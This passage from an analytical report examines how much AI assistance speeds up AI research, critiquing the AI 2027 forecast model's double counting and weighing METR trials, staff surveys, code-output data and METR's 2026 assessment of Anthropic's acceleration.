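The corrected rule never falls below 1, and its backcast roughly matches the estimates of past AI help by Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the group. Nobody had measurements to compare those estimates with, so the match shows only that the forecasters' guesses are consistent with one another.

Past gains also hardly constrain the future multiplier under this rule. From GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated gain grew about 110-fold, from 0.08% to 9%. Another 110-fold increase over a similar period would bring the multiplier to about 11, not far from Lifland's 8.5. But if GPT-3 had sped up algorithmic progress by 0.8% instead of 0.08%, the gain would have grown only 11-fold, and the same extrapolation would give a multiplier of about 2. I doubt anyone could distinguish a 0.08% speedup from a 0.8% one in practice. The 8.5 is therefore a guess about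 superhuman coders that the history of AI help neither supports nor rules out.

### A curve and a speedup together

The other criticism of the model is about the shape of its time-horizon trend. In 45% of Lifland's runs and 40% of Jurkovic's, the trend is superexponential even before the code adds any help from AI. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so a first doubling of 4.5 months is followed by doublings of 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. titotal pointed out that this would happen even if today's AI had a time horizon of a nanosecond. The intermediate speedups then shorten those 45 months to about two years.

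Here is how the curve and the speedup combine in the time-horizon method, using Lifland's median values and a required horizon of 10 years. I've left out the few months the model adds for making the coder fast and cheap.

| Trend | No speedup | Speedup as coded | Speedup as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 19 months | 24 months |

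The curve and the coded speedup each cut the time roughly in half, and together they cut it by almost three quarters. If both are based on the same intuition that progress is about to get faster, the forecast includes its effect twice.

Another critic of the code made a more specific version of this charge. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited METR's recent data as a reason to expect a superexponential trend, since the doubling time was 3.5 months from 2024 onward, compared with 7 months over the whole period. But AI help with research could alone explain that acceleration. Citing it as evidence for a superexponential trend and then adding AI help would use the same evidence twice.

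Lifland replied that these are separate effects. The curve describes how hard it is to lengthen the time horizon. Perhaps going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less effective compute than going from one-day to two-day tasks. AI help affects how quickly effective compute grows. If both effects are real, a forecaster should multiply them.

I think this is right in principle. On a plot of time horizon against effective compute, AI help moves a company along the line faster but doesn't bend it, so any bend would have to come from the tasks. But METR plots its trend against calendar time, where either AI help or the tasks would bend the line. Lifland's reply therefore works if the evidence for the curve comes from something other than METR's trend, or if past AI help was too small to have bent that trend noticeably.

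The forecasters themselves estimated that past AI help was small. The doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5, so the pace of progress doubled. A multiplier of 1.03 to 1.08 on half of all progress explains only a few percent of that increase. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested instead that the pace rose because companies had begun training models to carry out long tasks on their own.

The published code was not consistent with those estimates, and backcasts show the effect. Run backwards to the start of 2022, the superexponential curve alone gives a doubling time of eight or nine months, reasonably close to METR's long-run figure of seven. The published code also multiplied the pace in 2022 by about 0.63, which stretches the doubling time to about a year. The curve already accounted for the acceleration since 2022, so the code counted it twice by adding a large rise in AI help. When the AI Futures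 Project fixed the bug, the superexponential backcast fitted much better, because the adjustment for AI help could now slow past progress by only a few percent. The group admits that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had tried a backcast before publication.

For the runs with a constant doubling time, fixing the bug instead worsened the fit to the earliest models. Those runs had matched the early data fairly well only because the bug slowed past progress in the model. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months at a pace of 0.6 becomes 7.5 months, about what METR had measured. It's necessary to backcast the multiplier too, because a backcast of the time horizons alone would have favored the buggy version here, even though that version attributed the whole acceleration to AI help that the forecasters didn't believe in.

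### What supports the curve?

By December 2025, Lifland had agreed that METR's recent data were weak evidence for a superexponential trend, and he relied on conceptual arguments instead. This largely answers the objection that the model used the same evidence twice, but it also means that a large part of the forecast depends on arguments that are hard to test.

One of these arguments is that an AI better than human experts at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since task length means human working time. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the trend must become superexponential at some point. titotal doesn't find infinite horizons reasonable, but the argument seems fairly strong to me as a claim about METR's definition. However, it doesn't establish when the trend will bend. The trend could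 stay close to exponential until AI has nearly overtaken human experts, which Lifland considers conceivable but unlikely.

Lifland's other argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. Improving these skills helps with many kinds of long tasks, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge, so later doublings should be easier. titotal thinks the opposite could be true for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

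Lifland also tried to estimate the curve from personal experience of coding, without checking what the answers would imply for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years suggested 30%. Lifland concluded that the original 10% rule was too aggressive at short horizons and expects the bend to become substantial somewhere between weeks and months. These estimates are one person's intuitions, but they are about tasks and don't take AI help with research into account.

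The existing data provide little evidence about this. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. Whitfill and colleagues came closer to the right test when they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, and they found no upward bend. But those models could only do short tasks, where Lifland wouldn't expect much of a bend anyway.

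The Epoch Capabilities Index may be more useful here because a forecaster who uses it has no task-difficulty curve to confuse with AI help. The index doesn't measure tasks by human time, so Lifland's best guess is that it rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If so, the index can accelerate only when effective compute grows faster, whether because of AI help or something else, such as bigger budgets.

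### Three places where the curve and the speedup overlap

Even if the curve and the speedup are separate effects, a forecaster can mix them up when choosing numbers. In the AI 2027 model, this could have happened with the doubling time of 4.5 months, which already gives a lot of weight to the recent acceleration. At 7 months per doubling, Lifland's 16.3 doublings would take 114 months instead of 73. The same acceleration then served as an argument for the superexponential curve.

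I don't see a problem with using the recent slope in the superexponential runs, because a curve that gets steeper should start from its current slope, which is steeper than its average. In the runs with a constant doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the faster pace would last, and titotal objected that it might be temporary. METR's later fit for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months, which favours Lifland and Jurkovic. But if AI help caused part of the faster pace, the correction for past help has to be larger for a recent slope than for the long-run one.

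The benchmarks-and-gaps method has a clearer error. It restarts the time-horizon trend when AI saturates RE-Bench, with a median doubling time of about 3 months instead of 4.5. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's several reasons for the shorter doubling time was that a superexponential trend would have sped up by then. But the code used it in every run, including those that assumed an exponential or slowing trend. With median inputs, this part of the forecast needs about five doublings, which take 15 months instead of 23. The exponential runs therefore included part of a superexponential speedup and then added the intermediate speedups to it. The AI Futures Project agreed that this wasn't ideal but thought it made little difference, because the method's other obstacles account for more of the forecast time.

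The overlap is most explicit in a graph that many readers saw on the AI 2027 website. It showed a time-horizon curve on which each doubling was supposed to be 15% faster than the last, instead of the model's 10%. The AI Futures Project explained that it had drawn a simplified curve without a separate term for AI research help, and that one could view the higher percentage as a crude way of including that help. So a faster curve and a separate speedup can represent the same AI help. A forecaster who took the 15% from this graph and then added a progress multiplier would count that help twice, and the graph includes no warning about this.

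### How far the corrections moved the date

Lifland revised the time-horizon model in May 2025, before titotal published the critique, and its median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which added 13 months, was to account for ideas getting harder to find. The original code applied the whole multiplier to a fixed underlying pace, while in the revised version each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress.

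Fixing the interpolation bug moved the median again, to November 2029. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30% over the two rounds of corrections. titotal thought the model was too poorly supported to base decisions on. The AI Futures Project replied that a 30% chance is still a serious possibility and that the alternative to a flawed model is usually intuition alone.

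The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did, in significant part because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point.

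## Was AI help too small to show in past data?

Up to the end of 2025, AI help probably made overall progress less than 10% faster on average, so forecasters who ignored it when extending trends from that period made only a small error. This doesn't justify ignoring it in trends that run into 2026. Even a 20% speedup could have gone unnoticed in METR's measurements, so not seeing the help in that data doesn't establish that it was under 10%.

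### The exchange on LessWrong

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, posted on LessWrong in March 2025, introduced time horizons. In the comments, Kokotajlo argued that the time-horizon trend should be superexponential.

A reader objected that the trend line already included the effect of AI help. Machine learning engineers had been reporting significant and growing productivity gains for some time, the reader argued, so adding a further acceleration looked like "double-counting". Another commenter agreed that AI assistance had been speeding up AI progress, but put the effect so far at "single-digit percentage points", too small to distinguish from zero in the data. The commenter added that the effect would become large if trends continued, and that it might or might not outweigh a slowdown in scaling.

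The objector answered that research engineers were already reporting speedups of more than 3x, which ought to show up in the numbers. On this view, programmers' productivity had been growing exponentially for about two years, and without that growth the trend would have been slower, "though imo not massively slower". The objector suggested dropping the models from before 2022, and estimated by eye that this would give a doubling time of five to six months. (METR's old tasks later gave 5.4 months for models released since 2023.)

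Other commenters doubted the 3x figure. One of them, habryka, programmed most days on web front ends, where AI is especially useful, and reported a speedup of 1.5x, or perhaps 2x in a good week. Another claimed 3x for front-end work, but mainly because AI let them build an online shop without hiring help. A further criticism was that 3x faster engineering would speed up AI progress by much less than 3x, and one commenter guessed that it might make algorithmic progress 30% faster. The objector agreed, having meant the 3x to apply only to coding. The objector had also just asked an engineer again, who confirmed the 3x for writing code but said that the new bottleneck was waiting for experiments to run.

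### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median answer Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, got when he asked people. A 40-hour week then included 20 hours of coding. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the coding takes about 7 hours and the week's work takes about 27, so the researcher gets through work 1.5 times as fast.

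Experiments also take time to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labour. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of work was already waiting for compute. Under Greenblatt's formula from the first section, a labour uplift of 1.5 with fixed compute speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of $1.5^{0.55}$, or about 1.25.

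If algorithms again supply half of all progress, the overall pace rises to only about 1.12. For a labour uplift $U$, the last two steps together give

$$m = \frac{1 + U^{0.55}}{2}$$

The first step assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. But when coding takes less time, they can choose projects that need more of it. The Cobb-Douglas production function, a common economic formula, allows for this and gives a labour uplift of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, for the same coding speedup. The ranges below run from the fixed mix to the flexible one.

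| Coding speedup | Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.20–1.22x | 1.11–1.12x | 1.05–1.06x |
| 2x | 1.33–1.41x | 1.17–1.21x | 1.09–1.10x |
| 3x | 1.50–1.73x | 1.25–1.35x | 1.12–1.18x |

So habryka's 1.5x to 2x coding speedup is consistent with AI help adding roughly single-digit percentage points to the overall pace. But if engineers at the leading companies really were coding three times as fast in early 2025, AI help was adding 12–18%, which is slightly above that range.

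The conversion is rough. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. With those exponents and the fixed mix, the effect of 3x coding would range from 6% to 16%. Greenblatt also attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms instead of half, which would raise the central figure from 12% to 17%.

### Would METR's trend show it?

Suppose AI help had raised the pace of progress by 5%, 20% or 50% throughout a base period. Multiplying the measured doubling time by 1.05, 1.2 or 1.5 gives the doubling time without that help. If the result lies inside the confidence interval for the measured value, we can't tell from the data whether AI helped that much or not at all. The intervals here come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

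| Models in the fit | Measured doubling time | Without 5% help | Without 20% help | Without 50% help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 206 | 235 | 294 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days (129–211) | 173 | 198 | 248 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days (107–161) | 138 | 157 | 197 |

A 5% effect falls within the interval in every row, and a 50% effect falls outside it in every row. A 20% effect falls within the interval for both fits since 2023. It falls just outside the interval for the long-run fit, but that fit includes years like 2019, when nobody thinks AI was speeding up research by 20%.

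Other estimates are about as imprecise. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same measurements, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a different benchmark, gives 4.8 months with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. A 20% effect is at the edge of both intervals.

This test is also too generous, because it assumes that someone knows the pace without AI. In practice, an analyst would have to detect the help from a bend in the trend. Suppose the underlying doubling time is seven months and AI speeds up progress by 20% in the last year only. That year contains 14.4 months of progress at the underlying pace, and the extra 2.4 months raise the final model's time horizon by 27%. A 50% speedup would raise it by 81%. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from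 late 2025, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Without a year of 50% help, the same model would have scored about 177 minutes, which is inside that interval.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models together, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. But the choice of tasks also affects the slope, as the two fits since 2023 show. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. A 20% cut removes about as much as a year of 20% AI help would have added.

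The data therefore can't show that AI help was in the single digits. Help of 20% could have been there all along, and in the earlier example with 8 doublings and a future multiplier of 2, the milestone would then take 19.2 months instead of 16. With help of 5%, the error would be under a month, even if perfect data made that help obvious. A small $m_{\text{base}}$ keeps the forecast's error small, but evidence that it is small has to come from measuring the help itself. A visible bend in the trend wouldn't settle the matter either, because it could have another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted with reinforcement learning.

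### Trials with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025, while the LessWrong commenters were arguing. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026).

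This is strong evidence against a general 3x speedup in early 2025, but weaker evidence about AI companies. The developers knew their projects very well, and many had little experience with AI tools. Anthropic (2025) pointed out that the conditions in which AI slowed people down, such as large and familiar codebases, resemble the work its own staff chose not to give to AI.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are coding speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Even the larger speedup would raise the overall pace of AI progress by only about 3%.

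But METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the gains. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR ruled out AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this selection bias worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any single task took.

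As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials of this design miss the largest gains just as those gains become important. The trials suggest that coding speedups were small in early 2025, but we can't use them to estimate how large the speedups were a year later.

### What people report

Surveys give much higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed their work. They reported a median speedup of 3x on the tasks they did, but a median increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work, depending on the wording. In response to one of the value questions, they recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

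The 3x that engineers reported on LessWrong may well have been a speed figure too. The value figure matches labour uplift more closely. Workers recalled a value figure of 1.3x for March 2025, which would make overall progress about 8% faster. Their recollections are therefore consistent with the reply's single-digit estimate.

Staff at Anthropic reported faster growth. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said that AI made them 50% more productive on average, up from 20% a year earlier. After the company's engineers adopted its coding agent, Claude Code, the number of code changes merged per engineer per day rose 67%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median estimate was that they produced around 4x as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The AI Futures Project described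 the change in Anthropic's surveys as a rise from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months, although the published average for August 2025 was 1.5x.

There are good reasons to distrust these answers:

- In METR's first trial, the only study that compared self-reports with measured times for the same people and tasks, developers overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.
- Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that they would never have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI, and people may count such work as a gain.
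- METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates. METR could check the public work of two respondents who claimed gains of 10x or more, and it concluded that both had exaggerated.
- The samples may not be representative. Only about 2% of the people whom METR emailed responded to its survey.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had further problems. METR found that one cited in the company's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The company expects that the true gain in March 2026 was somewhat below 4x. In April, Redwood Research's Greenblatt made a low-confidence guess of 1.55x for research labour as a whole and 1.75x for engineering.

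This distrust strengthens the single-digit reply for the period before 2026. If people exaggerated when they recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, then $m_{\text{base}}$ was even closer to 1. For 2026, the same distrust leaves a wide range of possible true gains, because the reported gains are so much larger.

### Eight times as much code

A company's code records avoid the problem of self-reports. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, after AI models became able to run code and not just suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 they were eight times the 2024 level. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

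In July 2026, Kwa estimated what the eightfold increase implied for research. If coding took a share $\beta$ of researchers' time before AI, and code output has grown by a factor of $M$, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labour uplift of

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half of the time spent on coding, the uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. The formula includes no speedup on other work. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

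The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code replaces them poorly, researchers shift time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires each hour of coding to yield over 20 times as much as before. The time they save brings the uplift to 2.75. If code replaces other work very well, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so an hourly gain of about 4x is enough, and the uplift is 3.07. The earlier table's cautious assumption, a completely fixed mix of work, is impossible here because even instant coding could then only double the amount of code.

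The weak point is the eightfold increase, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. AI may use more lines of code for the same function, as it did in METR's first trial, where developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces the increase from 8x to 4.4x. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to about 2x. Researchers may also write more code because they are building tools that barely help their research, or because they enjoy coding with AI. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5x but noted that others at METR disagreed.

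### Which base periods are safe?

The formula for $m$ puts these estimates on a common scale. The figures below are calculated from each estimate as reported, assuming that algorithms account for half of all progress.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Staff recollection, Anthropic | 1.2x | 1.05x |
| March 2025 | Workers' recollection, METR | 1.3x | 1.08x |
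| August 2025 | Staff survey, Anthropic | 1.5x | 1.12x |
| Late 2025 | Code output up 2.5x, using the formula from Kwa | 1.6x | 1.14x |
| March 2026 | Workers' survey, METR | 2x | 1.23x |
| March 2026 | Staff poll, Anthropic | 4x | 1.57x |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt's guess, Redwood Research | 1.55x | 1.14x |
| Spring 2026 | Central estimate, Kwa | 2.5x | 1.33x |

Double counting barely affects METR's long-run trend, from 2019 to 2025, because AI help was close to zero for most of those years and its average effect was a few percent at most. For trends that start in 2023 or 2024 and end in 2025, the average effect was probably 5–10%. In the example with 8 doublings and a future multiplier of 2, correcting for this moves the milestone from 16 months away to between 16.8 and 17.6. Most of the figures for this period come from self-reports or from heavy users of AI at one company, so the real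 corrections may be smaller.

The reply began to fail around the start of 2026. The exact date depends on when the models in the fit were released, because a model released in January reflects research from the months before. Once the base period includes much of 2026, a forecaster can treat $m_{\text{base}}$ as 1 only by choosing the lowest estimates. The milestone in the example is about 18 months away using Greenblatt's guess and about 25 months away using the answer from Anthropic's staff.

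## How much AI help does the 2026 trend contain?

If METR's guesses are right, growth in AI help had raised Anthropic's pace of progress by October 2026 to about 1.7 times its pace in 2024 and most of 2025. A trend fitted to the company's newest models already contains much of that help, so a forecaster who extends the trend and also applies the 1.7 would count much of that help twice. But the figure depends on a judgement about why progress sped up, and others have explained the same acceleration with much less AI help, or none.

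### What METR saw at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen staff interviews and examined company figures on headcount, AI use, training compute and benchmark scores. It also saw measurements from pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

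The data included scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place these on the same timeline as public models by using the day each one became available to most employees. This date is also better for studying AI help, since a model can start speeding up research inside the company before the public hears of it. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

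Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider trying to separate AI help from other causes would most want the estimates of algorithmic progress. METR wrote that even with the removed evidence, much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

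### A slope 1.9 times as steep

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. An index like this also has to assume how task difficulty is distributed, because its points have no natural unit like minutes. If the hardest tasks are spaced further apart on the scale, recent gains look larger. Across METR's alternative analyses, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said most of the alternative difficulty assumptions fit the data about equally well.

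With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. METR also said its estimate might be too high because of overfitting to benchmarks or a slow stretch at Anthropic before the break (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

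Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. The judgement drew on the redacted evidence as well as AECI.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

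### From 2x to 1.7x

AP (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is the total pace, so someone who uses 2 as the progress multiplier credits AI with the effects of everything that changed at the company in a year, including new staff and new training methods.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. Partly from this guess, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration attributable to AI is 1.7 relative to historical levels.

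There is more than one way to take 80% of a doubling. If AI help and the other causes multiply each other, the natural split is in logarithms:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74 \qquad 2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$$

AI then contributes a factor of 1.74 and the other causes a factor of 1.15, which multiply to 2. Alternatively, the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase. Without AI's help the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or 1.67. Both methods give AI a factor of about 1.7. Adding 0.8 to 1 would give AI a factor of 1.8, but would leave the other causes a factor of only 1.11.

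The choice of method matters much less than the inputs. The table uses the logarithmic split.

| Total acceleration | AI causes 50% | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.18x | 1.31x | 1.4x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x | 2x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x | 3x |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3. If AI's share is 80%, its contribution would be about 1.2 or 2.4, respectively.

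Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would also require a large labour uplift, about 5x under the formula in the previous section if algorithms supply half of all progress. Anthropic's staff had reported 4x in March. By October, informal polls gave an average speedup of about 12x, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

### Extending the new slope or the old one

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of short posts on LessWrong, gives the new AECI slope on METR's graph as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an old slope of about 15. Suppose a forecaster's milestone is 30 points away.

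| Forecast | Points a year | Time for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Old slope, nothing added | 15 | 24 months |
| Old slope times 1.7 | 26 | 14 months |
| New slope, nothing added | 29 | 12 months |
| New slope times 1.7 | 49 | 7 months |

The second and third forecasts nearly agree, as they should, because one adds the AI help to a trend from before most of that help arrived, and the other takes the faster pace directly from the data. The remaining difference of three points a year comes from whatever else sped Anthropic up.

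The last forecast counts the AI help twice. Its 49 points a year could be right only if AI help grew by *another* factor of 1.7. METR's assessment isn't evidence of that further growth, because it estimates help that Anthropic already has.

The 1.7 needs no correction when applied to the old slope because both have the same baseline, March 2024 to October 2025. To compare the present with research without any AI, the forecaster also has to include the speedup AI already provided in that period, probably 5–10%, which brings the full multiplier to about 1.8. If AI is eventually expected to make progress three times as fast as it would be without AI, the new slope of 29 points a year should rise to 29 × 3/1.8, or about 48. Multiplying 29 by the full 3 gives 87, which counts AI's current help twice.

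Anthropic's safety policy uses a baseline closer to research without AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A company that has crossed it doesn't necessarily have a progress multiplier of 2, because other causes may have contributed to the doubling in total progress.

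### Help that grew during the year

This report has so far assumed that the new slope includes a single level of AI help. According to METR, however, factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and AI accounted for most of the acceleration only by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their forecast with an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November.

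If AI help grew this much, either the other causes of progress contributed less over time or the trend is accelerating. The two hypothetical histories below both average 29 points a year, with each gain compared to the old slope of 15 points a year.

| History | Date | Gain from AI | Gain from other causes | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | October 2025 | 1.2x | 1.58x | 29 |
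| Straight line | October 2026 | 1.67x | 1.14x | 29 |
| Bending line | October 2025 | 1.2x | 1.15x | 21 |
| Bending line | October 2026 | 2.1x | 1.15x | 37 |

In the first history, AI help made up for another cause of progress that was fading, perhaps the early gains from a new training method. AI help grew by 39% in a year, which was only enough to keep the trend line straight. If the other causes keep fading at the same rate, extending the line for another year already assumes that AI help will reach about 2.3x, so a forecaster may add only the help beyond that.

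In the second history, the current pace is 37 points a year, so a forecaster who extends the fitted pace of 29 underestimates current progress before adding any AI speedup.

The two histories reach the same score after a year and never differ by more than two points before then, a gap barely larger than the noise in the dates and scores. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and interpreted each pair as different versions of one underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new slope.

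### Did OpenAI's speedup reach Anthropic late?

After METR published its assessment, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposed an explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that does not depend on AI help. The industry's top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that this acceleration came from OpenAI, which then held the lead for a while. Anthropic's scores showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. That change is visible in public scores, without AECI or any internal models.

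So two companies each sped up once, rather than the leading edge of the industry speeding up twice, to four times its original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was reinforcement learning on reasoning at large scale.

Epoch AI's work supports the first half of this argument. It found that progress accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, its trend line for reasoning models is about 2.3 times as steep as the one for other models. A change in training method can therefore plausibly produce a break in the trend as large as Anthropic's.

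The second half is harder to assess. Anthropic had offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with a step-by-step reasoning mode, since February 2025, so the late arrival would have to be in the *scale* of its reinforcement learning. METR saw the company's internal measurements of that training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but readers can't check how it weighed them. METR also thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025, so nostalgebraist could be right about what started the break and wrong about what kept it going a year later.

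Slopes on AECI and Epoch AI's index are also hard to compare because the two indices may not share a unit. If their points were equivalent, Anthropic's old pace of 15 points a year would already have matched the industry's pace after the arrival of reasoning models, and a second doubling would look new. But nostalgebraist's comparison between companies uses only Epoch AI's index, on which Anthropic's slope before its break was only a bit higher than OpenAI's before 2024.

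Company revenue shows a similar pattern. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. An industry trend in capability can likewise get steeper when a different company takes the lead, even if no company's research sped up at that time.

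This may also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025, contains OpenAI's speedup, so the industry's old slope was probably steeper than Anthropic's, which would make the ratio of new slope to old smaller.

### A jump to a larger model

Anthropic may instead have made one large improvement and then returned to its usual pace. Writing before METR's assessment, Todd warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect a jump in training compute that the company couldn't keep repeating. If so, a trend line drawn through the jump would be too steep, and a forecaster who extended it would be assuming another jump of the same size every year.

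In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the unreleased models included, the later scores are too high for that, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also thought that the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

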